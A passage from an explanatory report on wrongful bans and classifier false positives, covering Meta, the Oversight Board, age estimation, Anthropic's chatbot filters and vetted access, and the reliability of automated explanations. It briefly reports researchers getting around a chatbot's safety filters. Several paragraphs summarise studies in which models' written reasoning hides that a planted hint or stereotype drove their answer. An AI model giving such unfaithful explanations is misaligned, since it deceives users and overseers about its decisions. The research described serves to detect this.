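Some of the bans may have followed real violations by someone else. Athenia Rodney, who has run a group celebrating Juneteenth for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. Meta restored them only when the Times intervened. A Toronto woman whose accounts Meta disabled in September 2026 found a record of suspicious login attempts shortly before the ban, though nobody has established that they caused it. If hackers posted the violating material, a better classifier wouldn't help, because it would flag their posts too. The platform would have to check whether the owner controlled the account at the time.

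The number of wrongful bans can't be worked out from the available figures. A petition about the bans had more than 60,000 signatures by July 2026, but people can sign without having lost an account, and many who have lost one won't have heard of it. Some people who complain probably did break the rules. Meta restored many accounts after press enquiries, which shows that its appeals process misses clear mistakes, but journalists tend to pick the most convincing cases, so these don't show how often that happens.

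Meta removes so many accounts that even a low error rate would affect thousands of people. By Meta's own count, reported in The Wire (2026), the company removed 36 million pieces of child exploitation content and 4 million accounts in a year. An error rate of 1% for the accounts would mean 40,000 wrongful removals, and a rate of 0.1% would mean 4,000. The error rates Meta publishes are for posts rather than accounts, so they can't be used to tell which figure is closer.

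### The Oversight Board's first decision on a ban

On 4 June 2026, in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, the Oversight Board ruled for the first time on whether Meta had been right to ban a user permanently. Meta itself had referred the case. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over the face of a female journalist, and a third called her a "whore". Meta also submitted a post that used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and one that showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation.

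The Board upheld the ban and the removal of all five posts. It considered the bullseye images credible threats to shoot the journalist and noted that many earlier strikes had not changed the user's behaviour. It mainly criticised Meta for acting too slowly. Meta did not review either threat promptly, and the journalist had to complain to people she knew at the company. After these contacts first complained internally, Meta removed only the insult. It recognised the threats after a second internal complaint. The Board pointed out that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

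More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission, mostly from people who didn't understand why Meta had banned them or believed the reason was wrong. Many said that Meta had falsely accused them of child sexual exploitation, that they couldn't appeal or that they couldn't download their content. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments are weak evidence of how common wrongful bans are, but they closely match the complaints the BBC received.

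The Board also found that Meta's rules contradict each other. One page says a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes, while another says it takes ten. With strikes that last a year, the beautician in the earlier example has a 30% chance of having at least five on a given day, but only a 0.4% chance of having at least ten.

On Instagram, Meta doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules. Its main penalty short of a ban is to block live broadcasting, which is available only to users with more than 1,000 followers. Meta had imposed this penalty on this account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, although the posts in the case weren't live broadcasts. The Board suggested making an account read-only temporarily, which would at least stop the user from doing what led to the penalty.

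The Board found no clear framework for deciding when to ban someone for "egregious" violations. Meta's reviewers consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which are so broad that two reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. Reviewers also have no option between a permanent ban and the ordinary strike system. The Board wants more detailed criteria that still leave room for judgement, and a long but temporary suspension for cases with mitigating circumstances.

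Because the case was a pilot, the Board chose to offer principles for the whole industry rather than formal recommendations, although the digital-rights group SMEX describes these findings as recommendations. It said platforms should publish the number of strikes that leads to each penalty and say which violations bring an immediate ban. They should tell banned users which rule they broke and whether automation or a government request was involved, and this information should remain available to users after they lose the account. Appeals should let people explain themselves in writing and should not simply rerun the same software on the same inputs. Human reviewers should get the borderline cases first. The Board also asked for public figures on bans, broken down by rule, region and language, with immediate bans counted separately from those based on strikes. Such figures would be a first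 step towards estimating the number of wrongful bans.

Another proposal is for companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten violence. This could protect people whose harassers move from platform to platform, as this journalist's did. But a false accusation could then spread between companies as it already does between linked accounts, so the companies would need a way to withdraw a warning.

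Meta welcomed the decision, noted that the Board had upheld its ban, and promised initial responses after a review. It normally has to answer formal recommendations within 60 days, but that deadline presumably doesn't apply to principles. The Board's current rules don't let it take ordinary users' appeals against bans, but it expects to make formal recommendations in later account cases, one of which it announced on 2 December 2026. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta banned an Instagram account for a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders and a racial slur in its name. The account had posted nothing else, so the Board will have to decide how much a platform can infer about a person from a name and a picture.

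### Estimating a user's age

Platforms also restrict accounts when software estimates that the owner is too young. The software is classifying the person, so someone can be restricted without having done anything wrong. Some systems estimate age from a selfie, others from behaviour such as what a person watches or searches for.

Australia has required large social media platforms to keep out under-16s since December 2025. In an earlier government-commissioned trial, software that estimated school students' ages from their faces came within 18 months of the true age in 85% of cases, Australia's ABC News reported in June 2025. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about one year. A platform that rejects everyone with an estimate below 16 would then wrongly reject about 17% of people who have just turned 17 and 3% of those who have just turned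 18. It would also let in about 17% of those who have just turned 15.

To keep out more children, the platform could demand further proof from anyone who appears to be under 18. With this safety margin, only about 0.2% of 15-year-olds would get in on the estimate alone, but half of those who have just turned 18 and 17% of those who have just turned 19 would have to prove their age. Large errors are also more common than the bell curve predicts. In the same trial, the software repeatedly placed 15-year-olds in their 20s and 30s, and equally large underestimates would affect adults well over the age limit.

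Age estimates based on behaviour can fail for other reasons, for instance when a child watches cartoons on a parent's account. YouTube introduced this kind of estimation in the United States in August 2025. Adults misclassified as minors can correct the mistake with a government ID, a credit card or a selfie. In an ordinary appeal, the platform reviews material it already has, but here the user has to provide new and often more sensitive data to correct the platform's error.

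In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed data at a customer-service vendor, possibly including photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The vendor had used the photos to review appeals about age. Appealing a wrong age decision therefore put users at risk of identity theft. Platforms can reduce this risk by accepting proof of age that doesn't reveal a person's identity, and by deleting IDs as soon as they have checked them.

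### Temporary holds and swift bans

Temporary penalties limit the damage of an error because the platform can undo it before the user has lost much. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, recommend time-outs and limits on particular features before a permanent ban. They say there is strong evidence that removing a violating post makes people less likely to offend again, though some will persist.

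A temporary hold requires less certainty than a ban, so a platform can impose one sooner. In the earlier example, the formula required a 90% probability of a violation for a permanent ban. A three-day hold on an innocent account might be only a quarter as bad as leaving an offender active for those three days, in which case the same formula requires only 20%. The platform could put a suspicious account on hold immediately and let a person decide whether to ban it. In the Board's case, a hold after the first bullseye image would have protected the journalist much sooner, without committing Meta to a permanent ban. A reviewer still has to follow up, and the software has to apply the hold as intended. Discord's software did not do so when it banned people over images of grids.

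Even a short hold can also do harm. No Kings lost its Instagram account for only 90 minutes, but it happened in the middle of its protests. During a hold, platforms could at least preserve the user's data and, unless they suspect illegal images, let the user download it.

The case for swift bans is strongest for fake accounts. Meta (2026) reports acting against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, or about 12 million a day. At one minute per account, reviewing them all would take about 25,000 people working eight hours a day. A program can also create new accounts faster than people can review old ones, so warnings and time-outs would achieve little.

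Skeadas and colleagues would therefore allow bans in bulk for accounts that software seems to have created, and require human review before a permanent ban on an established account run by a person. This seems sensible, but it depends on telling the two kinds of account apart, which Meta failed to do with No Kings. Requiring review would also make old accounts more attractive to hackers, who could use the delay before a ban to do more damage. A temporary hold would reduce that problem too, since it stops whoever controls the account from using it while the reviewer finds out who that is.

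## Safety filters on AI chatbots

Companies that offer AI chatbots also use classifiers, but to check private conversations rather than public posts. The companies mainly want to stop the chatbot from helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, for example. A false positive usually means that the user doesn't get an answer, though some violations can also lead to a ban.

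### How the filters work

A chatbot's model learns during training to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers check the conversation as it happens. At Anthropic, these classifiers are Claude models. The company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains that it instructs or trains each one to detect a specific type of harm, and that several can run at once. They can react to the user's request or to the answer the model is producing.

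Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised one of these classifiers. Staff rewrote the rules that separate allowed topics from blocked ones, asked experts to comment, and then produced new training examples from the rules. They retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests while letting more harmless ones through.

The mildest response to a flag is to have a less capable model answer. Anthropic can also block the answer, warn the user, or suspend or ban the account. Like the social media platforms, it reports CSAM to NCMEC. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Matches with known files led to 12,614, and a classifier for new material led to 2,018. Errors are probably more common among the classifier's reports, as on other platforms, but these totals don't show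 how many there were.

### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong filters, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. When Fable's classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time this happened.

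Many of the resulting false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks despite knowing they are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Fable 5 had a much larger margin than any earlier model. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology requests.

The cybersecurity filter soon became stricter. Three days after the release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, acting on a report that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's filters to find software flaws. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier meant to prevent such workarounds, which also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

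Anthropic's own tests had found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. By the company's account, then, the new classifier caused more false alarms for programmers and added very little protection, although it may have helped to reassure the government.

The filters have since become less strict. In August, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related transfers to the weaker model. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity filter per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of this second drop came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. The 60% could therefore include requests that were correctly blocked under the old rule, so it does not necessarily reflect a more accurate classifier.

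### Why a low overall rate can hide a high one

Anthropic's figures for Fable have different denominators. One of them, the rate at which the model itself refuses harmless test prompts, is a false positive rate, but none gives the false positive rate of the separate classifiers:

| Published figure | What it is measured against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Filters triggered in under 5% of sessions (June 2026) | All Fable 5 sessions, on any subject | How many of the triggers were mistakes |
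| "Very low" rates of refusing harmless prompts (June 2026) | Test prompts about the usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias | How often the separate classifiers blocked specialist work |
| About 85% fewer biology transfers (August 2026) | Biology transfers under the launch filter | How many harmless biology requests the filter still caught |
| About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions (September 2026) | Interventions per Claude Code session under Fable 5's earlier filter | How much of the fall came from greater accuracy |

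A filter's trigger rate across all sessions is a particularly poor guide for specialists. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sessions involve professional biology, and the filter interrupts 90 of those and 198 (2%) of the other 9,900. The company could truthfully say that its filters trigger in less than 3% of sessions, although biologists would lose the better model in 90% of theirs.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, which reports the company's results in drug design, acknowledges that the company's most capable model blocked life science research tasks. Even after the August update, Fable passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Anthropic considered it unusable for professional biology research.

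Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had switched to Opus 4.8 for his routine incident response and forensics work. These were one expert's first tests, so they don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that the filter reacted more to the subject than to any sign of bad intent.

Anthropic doesn't always count such cases as errors. Its system card for Fable 5.1, a document about the model's abilities and risks, defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". A vaccine researcher's question about a virus may be innocent, but if Anthropic means to block all such questions, the classifier has worked correctly. As with the Moscow attack footage on Facebook, a better classifier wouldn't help, because the dispute is over the rule itself. According to the same card, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity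 filters produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but Anthropic still expects them to trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

Since Fable and Mythos are the same model, comparing their scores roughly shows how much the filters lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the versions released in November 2026 were closer on a test of scientific research, where Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes this gap to the filters. The two tests cover different work, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the filters improved. The scores are also averages, which can hide large losses on a few tasks, as the rate for all sessions can.

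### The case for blocking harmless requests

Anthropic argues that missing a single harmful biology request could be catastrophic. It says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user abilities they would not find elsewhere. The same work can serve good and bad purposes. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Someone planning an attack could present their work as this kind of research.

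If helping an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as needlessly sending a user to a weaker model, the company should make that switch whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.01%. Almost everyone it flags will then be innocent. This can still be the right choice, because the user gets an answer from a capable model and loses much less than someone whose account is banned. It is also better for most users than the main alternative Anthropic considered, delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

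Whether a filter should block a request depends on harms that nobody can measure well. A company can justify blocking any number of harmless requests by imagining a terrible enough attack that the filter might miss. Blocking research also harms people, such as patients who get a new drug later than they could have, and they are much harder to identify than the victims of an attack. Anthropic believes AI can do the most good in biology and medicine, so it should treat these delays as a serious harm. A 0.01% chance of an attack may justify a weaker answer, but it would be far too low a threshold for a ban.

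### Vetted access

For specialists, the main remedy is to apply for looser filters. Anthropic has one programme for security work and another for the life sciences. Since October 2026 the first has had three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
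| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | None |

OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 it was expanding to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*, 2026). Users in the highest tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security tasks. At the time, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). The two approaches have since become more alike, because Anthropic now lets individuals apply for its lowest tier.

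Vetting users gives the company information that a classifier lacks. A security professional and a criminal can ask the same question, so even a perfect reading of the text may not distinguish them. Suppose 100,000 people ask such a question and 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000, are criminals. If they all apply and vetting approves 90% of the honest applicants and 1% of the criminals, only about 1 in 90,000 approved users is a criminal, so the company can safely give this group much looser filters.

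However, the remaining group has 9,990 honest people and 99 criminals, so about 1 in 100 is a criminal, ten times the original share. Under the cost formula, the company should then make its ordinary filters stricter, even though 99% of that group is honest.

Some of these people had no realistic chance of approval. Anthropic's security programme isn't open to free-plan users, and freelancers can't get permission for offensive testing. A small testing firm without an established credential must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide evidence of recent work. Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. As with age estimation, they have to hand over sensitive data to get around a filter that may have been wrong about them.

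Anthropic also considers the legal environment in an applicant's country and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These criteria are understandable for a company worried about misuse, but an honest applicant can do little about them. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations.

OpenAI's rules for biology favour people affiliated with institutions. Applicants for its trusted access need a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard filters can cause "high friction for some researchers". An independent biologist would struggle to meet these conditions for access, even if their work was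 harmless.

Vetting is therefore only a partial form of redress, because it changes how the filters treat a person in the future without a review of the blocked request. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Anthropic warns that the filters may still block work that an accepted applicant's tier allows. A programmer who triggers the cybersecurity filter while fixing an ordinary bug has little reason to apply and would benefit more from a better classifier.

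The companies also have a commercial interest in these decisions. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the companies now help decide which security firms can use the best tools, and that selective access lets them limit misuse while making money from powerful models. A rejected firm may lose business to an approved competitor. This is a good reason to have someone outside the company review rejections.

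### Bans and appeals at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the number of appeals and the number of bans it overturns. The percentages here follow from those figures:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Bans overturned | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
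| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic issued fewer bans in the first half of 2025, at 690,000, and received 35,000 appeals, or 5.1 per 100 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and overturned about 25 times as many bans, so the reversal rate roughly tripled. The totals don't show whether more of the bans were wrong, reviewers looked at appeals more carefully, or Anthropic was banning a different mix of accounts. But such a rise in the reversal rate during so large an increase in bans is a warning sign, and Anthropic should explain it.

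If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million would have been mistakes. The true number is probably much lower, because people who run fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. Anthropic says companies trying to copy its models often use thousands of such accounts. But some wrongly banned people presumably gave up and opened an account elsewhere, and reviewers may have rejected some justified appeals.

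These figures are also weak evidence about the safety filters because they combine bans made for different reasons. Anthropic bans people for repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaking its terms of service, or creating an account in a country it doesn't serve. Someone in such a country could lose an account without ever asking a dangerous question. Separate figures for each reason would show whether the filters were contributing to wrongful bans.

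A ban from Claude leaves the user with more than Google left Mark after it flagged his photos. Anthropic lets people with individual accounts log in to export their data after a ban for violating its usage policy. Banned users can also log in to appeal.

### What public complaints can add

People who have lost an account or can't get an answer often complain online, and their complaints could reveal problems that company figures don't show. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for descriptions of harm from AI. The model selected 575,000 posts, which the researchers then sorted into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones.

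The selection itself contains many false positives. The researchers checked 50 selected and 50 rejected posts, and only 70% of the selected ones concerned harm from AI. They report a recall of 97%, but this is too high for the whole collection, because the model rejected about nine posts for every one it selected. One of the 50 rejected posts they checked was relevant. If that 2% rate held for all rejected posts, the model would have missed about 100,000 relevant ones and its recall would be about 80%, though one error is too few for a precise estimate.

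Even a perfect selection of Reddit posts wouldn't show the rate of wrongful bans or wrongly blocked answers. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the researchers don't treat the posts as representative of the public. A post also gives only one side of a dispute, and nobody knows how many people had the same experience without writing about it. Complaints are more useful for discovering a new kind of problem or noticing a sudden increase after a company changes its filters.

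The study may also miss some wrongful bans, because Rowe and colleagues told the model to leave out posts that contained only generic complaints about account access or company policy. This makes sense in a study of harm from AI, since many such posts concern passwords or prices. But it could also have excluded people who wrote only that they had lost their Claude account and didn't know why.

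## Why decisions are hard to explain, and what users are told

Someone who doesn't know why a platform removed their post or closed their account can't say what the platform got wrong. Users may not get a useful explanation for three reasons. The platform's own engineers may be unable to say why a model gave the post a high score. The platform may know more but withhold it so that abusers can't exploit it. And the notice sent to the user may leave out facts the platform could safely share. Only the first is a hard scientific problem, and much of what a wrongly flagged person needs to know doesn't depend on solving it.

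### What the model reacted to

If a classifier gives the student's Halloween photo a self-harm score of 0.97, the score measures how strongly the classifier responded but doesn't identify what it responded to. The trigger could have been the red lines on the forearm, the bathroom tiles behind it or the lighting. A reason would be a claim the student can dispute, such as "the photo shows fresh cuts".

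Feature attribution is a family of methods that divide a score among the parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. The simplest method deletes one word at a time and records how far the score falls. Suppose an invented classifier gives the harmless sentence "Nobody should hurt gay people" a hate score of 0.90:

| Deleted word | Score without it | Attribution |
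|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| should | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| hurt | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| gay | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| people | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The classifier reacted to "hurt" and "gay". The table could show an engineer that the classifier ignores "Nobody", the word that makes the sentence harmless, because its score is tiny. But a notice listing the two highest-scoring words would mislead the author, who did nothing wrong by using them.

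The attributions add up to 1.07, which is more than the whole score. "Hurt" and "gay" raise the score mainly in combination, so deleting either one removes the same effect, and the method counts it twice. The method can also miss an effect when either of two words is enough to raise the score. Suppose a comment scores 0.9 if it contains "idiot", "moron" or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. If it contains both, deleting one changes nothing, so each word gets an attribution of zero, although together they raise the score by 0.8.

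Other methods give different attributions for the same word. Adding "idiot" to a version of the comment without either insult raises the score by 0.8. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added, and they give "idiot" 0.4. The attribution of one word in one comment can therefore be 0, 0.4 or 0.8 with the same classifier, depending on the method. Deletion also produces fragments that people don't write, such as "Nobody should gay people", so the classifier's scores for them may mean very little.

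Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, which is that many toxic texts contain no words that capture the toxicity by themselves. One of Hu's test sentences is "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". An attribution method might put most of the weight on "disabled" and "not", but the sentence is objectionable because of the policy it proposes.

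### Reasons written by a language model

Large language models can explain a verdict in ordinary sentences, but many of their explanations don't reflect what actually determined the answer. Researchers call such explanations unfaithful. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which models often based their answers on a social stereotype and then justified them without mentioning it. A moderation model with the same flaw could flag a comment because it is written in African American English and then describe the comment as "aggressive in tone".

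*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions with planted hints, such as a user's opinion about the right answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 40% of cases for the worst model and 90% for the best. An earlier study found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

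When models answered exam questions with planted hints, a keyword search suggested that their thinking acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time, but their final answers did so only 28.6% of the time. This matters because a platform would probably base a notice on the final answer. However, these exam questions differ greatly from moderation. The rates also depend on the method, as three ways of judging whether the reasoning was faithful gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases.

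The closest evidence on moderation comes from *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), which studies small models that check chatbot conversations by writing out their reasoning and then giving a verdict. When Na had a model write its reasoning again several times and took the majority verdict, the outcome changed for only 5% of inputs. That alone proves little, because sound reasoning would also lead to the same verdict each time.

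But Na also estimated from the model's internal state how strongly it leaned towards "harmful". The estimate was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. A model trained on the same data to give verdicts without any reasoning was just as accurate. The reasoning seems mostly to have justified a verdict the model had already reached. The models Na tested have at most three billion parameters, so this may not hold for the much larger ones that big platforms can afford.

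*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models by deleting individual steps from their reasoning. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, 74 to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, so unfaithful reasoning is not inevitable. The paper calls reasoning with few necessary steps "decorative", which may be too harsh because, as with the two insults, deleting one of two sufficient reasons doesn't change the answer even if the model used both.

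Mothilal and colleagues tested whether models' answers are consistent with the reasons they give. They asked three Llama models and a Ministral model whether a text was toxic and why, then showed the model one of its reasons and asked whether it was enough. The researchers argue that each reason for calling a text toxic should be sufficient, since a single violation makes it toxic. The explanations sounded plausible at first, but the models' later answers were often inconsistent with them. Requiring each reason to be sufficient is debatable, because two weak signs of hostility can be convincing only in combination. Still, a user who receives a list of reasons would want to know which ones the decision depends on.

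An unfaithful explanation can still be useful in an appeal. If the author of a post is told that it contains a threat and it doesn't, they can point this out, whatever really caused the verdict. The explanation does harm when somebody uses it to predict what the model will do next. An author may rewrite the sentence identified in the notice and get flagged again, or an engineer may fix the wrong fault.

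Platforms could test whether an explanation gives the real reason for a decision by changing the part of the post it cites and checking whether the decision changes. Training may also make explanations more accurate. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that changed its answer to a moral question because of a user's opinion but didn't mention the opinion in its reasoning. After the training, its reasoning stated that it was deferring to the user, so a reader could tell how it would have answered otherwise.

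### Opposite verdicts from equally accurate models

A complete explanation of why one model flagged a post would still not show that another, equally accurate model might have allowed it. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) measured how often such models disagree. They trained a language model 40 times to detect toxic text, using the same examples and changing only the random seed, which sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a popular public model and compared their verdicts on four collections of text.

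At least two of the 35 versions disagreed on 34% of the texts. This figure can only rise as researchers add more versions, so it exaggerates how much depends on chance for any one user. A more informative measure is how often two randomly chosen versions disagreed, which was 8.3% on average. If a company had retrained its model with a different seed, about one in 12 of these verdicts would have changed. The researchers kept 16 versions of a second model, and the results were similar. At least two versions disagreed on 24% of the texts, and two randomly chosen versions disagreed on 6.9% on average.

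Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who flip coins, though the coins are heavily weighted. On the disputed texts, the versions split about 86% to 14% on average, or roughly 30 versions against five. The texts were also unusually difficult, since researchers had designed several of the collections to challenge such software. The public model used as the standard judged only 58 to 83% of them correctly, depending on the collection. Ordinary posts would probably cause much less disagreement.

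Ambiguous texts explain only part of the problem. The versions gave conflicting results more often on texts that had divided human annotators, but they also did so on some that all the annotators had labeled the same way. The rate of conflict also varied by subject. At least two versions gave different results on about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people and about 30% of texts attacking women or men for their sex.

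Nobody can discover this effect of chance by examining the one model a platform uses. Each of the 35 versions would normally give the same verdict every time it ran, because the randomness was in the training. If a different random seed would have kept a post up, an honest explanation of its removal would have to mention the seed, which has nothing to do with the post or the rule.

Platforms that use a large language model typically choose an existing one rather than train their own from scratch. The later evidence on such choices is more reassuring. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared two openly available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which scored equally well on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. They usually gave the same label. Agreement was lowest on posts that Bluesky had labelled, at 0.78 on a scale like Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect.

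Some of the remaining disagreements concerned only the reason. For one crude taunt about Christ, Gemma chose "intolerance" because the post targeted Christians, while Qwen chose "rude" because of the language. In other cases, Gemma labeled a post rude and Qwen labeled it harmless. The researchers asked both models which parts of Bluesky's policy supported their decisions. When the models agreed, they mostly cited the same rules. In disputes over rudeness, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude", while Qwen cited the exceptions.

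This is easier to defend than a different random seed, because a person can read the two rules and argue about which one applies. But people may not settle the argument. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each dispute, their agreement was only 0.27 on a similar scale.

Other studies find larger differences between systems, but they don't compare systems matched for accuracy. For example, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B flagged Hu's sentence about disabled children, but OLMo-2-7B, which flags little in general, did not. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. Mistral's moderation service gave hateful sentences about "woke people" an average score of 0.94, while OpenAI's gave them 0.42. These services may use their scales differently, so different scores needn't mean opposite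 decisions. But a small site that switched suppliers and kept its old threshold would treat the same posts very differently.

How much models disagree also depends on the subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that language models were more reliable at spotting overt harm, such as violence, than problems in AI-written financial advice. Results also vary with the wording of the policy. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) gave models the same rules in different styles. Some capable models were about five percentage points more accurate on hate speech when the rules were written like instructions for human annotators than when they were more structured, but average accuracy across all rules barely changed. A company that looked only at the average could switch styles without noticing that it had changed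 which hateful posts it removes.

A platform could reduce this arbitrariness by having several models vote, or by running a second model and sending the disagreements to a person. At the rate Gomez and colleagues found, the person would have to review about one in 12 difficult texts. That would be expensive for a large platform, but the platform could limit the check to posts it is about to remove.

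### What secrecy protects

Platforms also withhold some of what they know, and they have a serious argument for doing so. An explanation that helps an innocent person correct a mistake can also help an abuser avoid detection. For example, a spammer who learns that the limit is 50 links an hour can post 49, and someone who learns which words triggered a hate speech filter can misspell them.

This is a good argument against publishing thresholds, scores and the signals that reveal fake accounts. But secrecy offers limited protection against professional abusers, because they can experiment. Suppose the limit is somewhere between 1 and 1,000 links an hour. A spammer can try 500 with one account, then 250 or 750 with the next, depending on whether the first survived. Repeating this finds the exact limit with about ten accounts, but an ordinary user with a single account can't do it.

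The argument is much weaker against a notice that names only the post and the rule. An abuser already knows what they posted, and the rules are public. The same two facts can greatly help an innocent person. The Texan who suspected that Meta had banned her over a bikini photo could have proved her age and her friend's if the notice had confirmed that the photo was the reason. People whose accounts had been hacked could have seen at once that the post wasn't theirs. Platforms could therefore tell banned users which rule they broke, as the Oversight Board has called for, with little loss of security.

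A full explanation can sometimes do harm. If a platform tells an offender which file matched a database of child abuse images, the offender learns that the file is listed and that the police may be on their way. When a ban is based on a link between accounts, naming the other account could expose a stranger. In such cases, the platform can name the rule and withhold the rest.

The need for secrecy can also end. After the police cleared Mark, the Californian father, Google no longer needed to withhold its reasons to protect an investigation.

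### Demotion without notice

Platforms are most secretive when they restrict a post without telling its author. In shadow banning, or hidden demotion, the post stays online and looks normal to its author, but the platform shows it to fewer people or leaves it out of searches and recommendations. In *Great Disappearance Acts*, Friedmann (2026) argues that this practice chills free expression and limits accountability, and that the EU's AI Act and China's rules on recommendation algorithms only partly address it.

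When a platform demotes a post without telling its author, the author has little chance of noticing. If someone's posts usually get 200 to 2,000 views, a post with 150 may have interested few people, or the platform may have demoted it. An author who doesn't know about a demotion can't appeal it, so a mistaken one is missing from the figures for appeals and reversals. A platform that replaced half of its removals with hidden demotions could report fewer complaints even if it made just as many mistakes.

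Platforms also have a reason to hide demotion from users. A spammer who learns of a ban will open a new account, but may go on posting to nobody if the ban is hidden. This could work against careless spammers, but careful ones can use a second account to check whether their posts are visible. Hidden demotion may therefore deceive ordinary users for longer than it deceives professional spammers, who have the motive and the means to check.

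The line between this practice and ordinary ranking is also hard to draw. Every feed that ranks posts puts some of them near the bottom, and users don't expect a notice when a post ranks low because it is dull. The case for a notice is strong when the platform lowers a post because it considers the content illegal or against its rules. Posts that a platform considers close to breaking a rule fall in between. The platform may call lowering them ranking rather than punishment, although the effect on the author is the same.

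### What EU law requires a notice to contain

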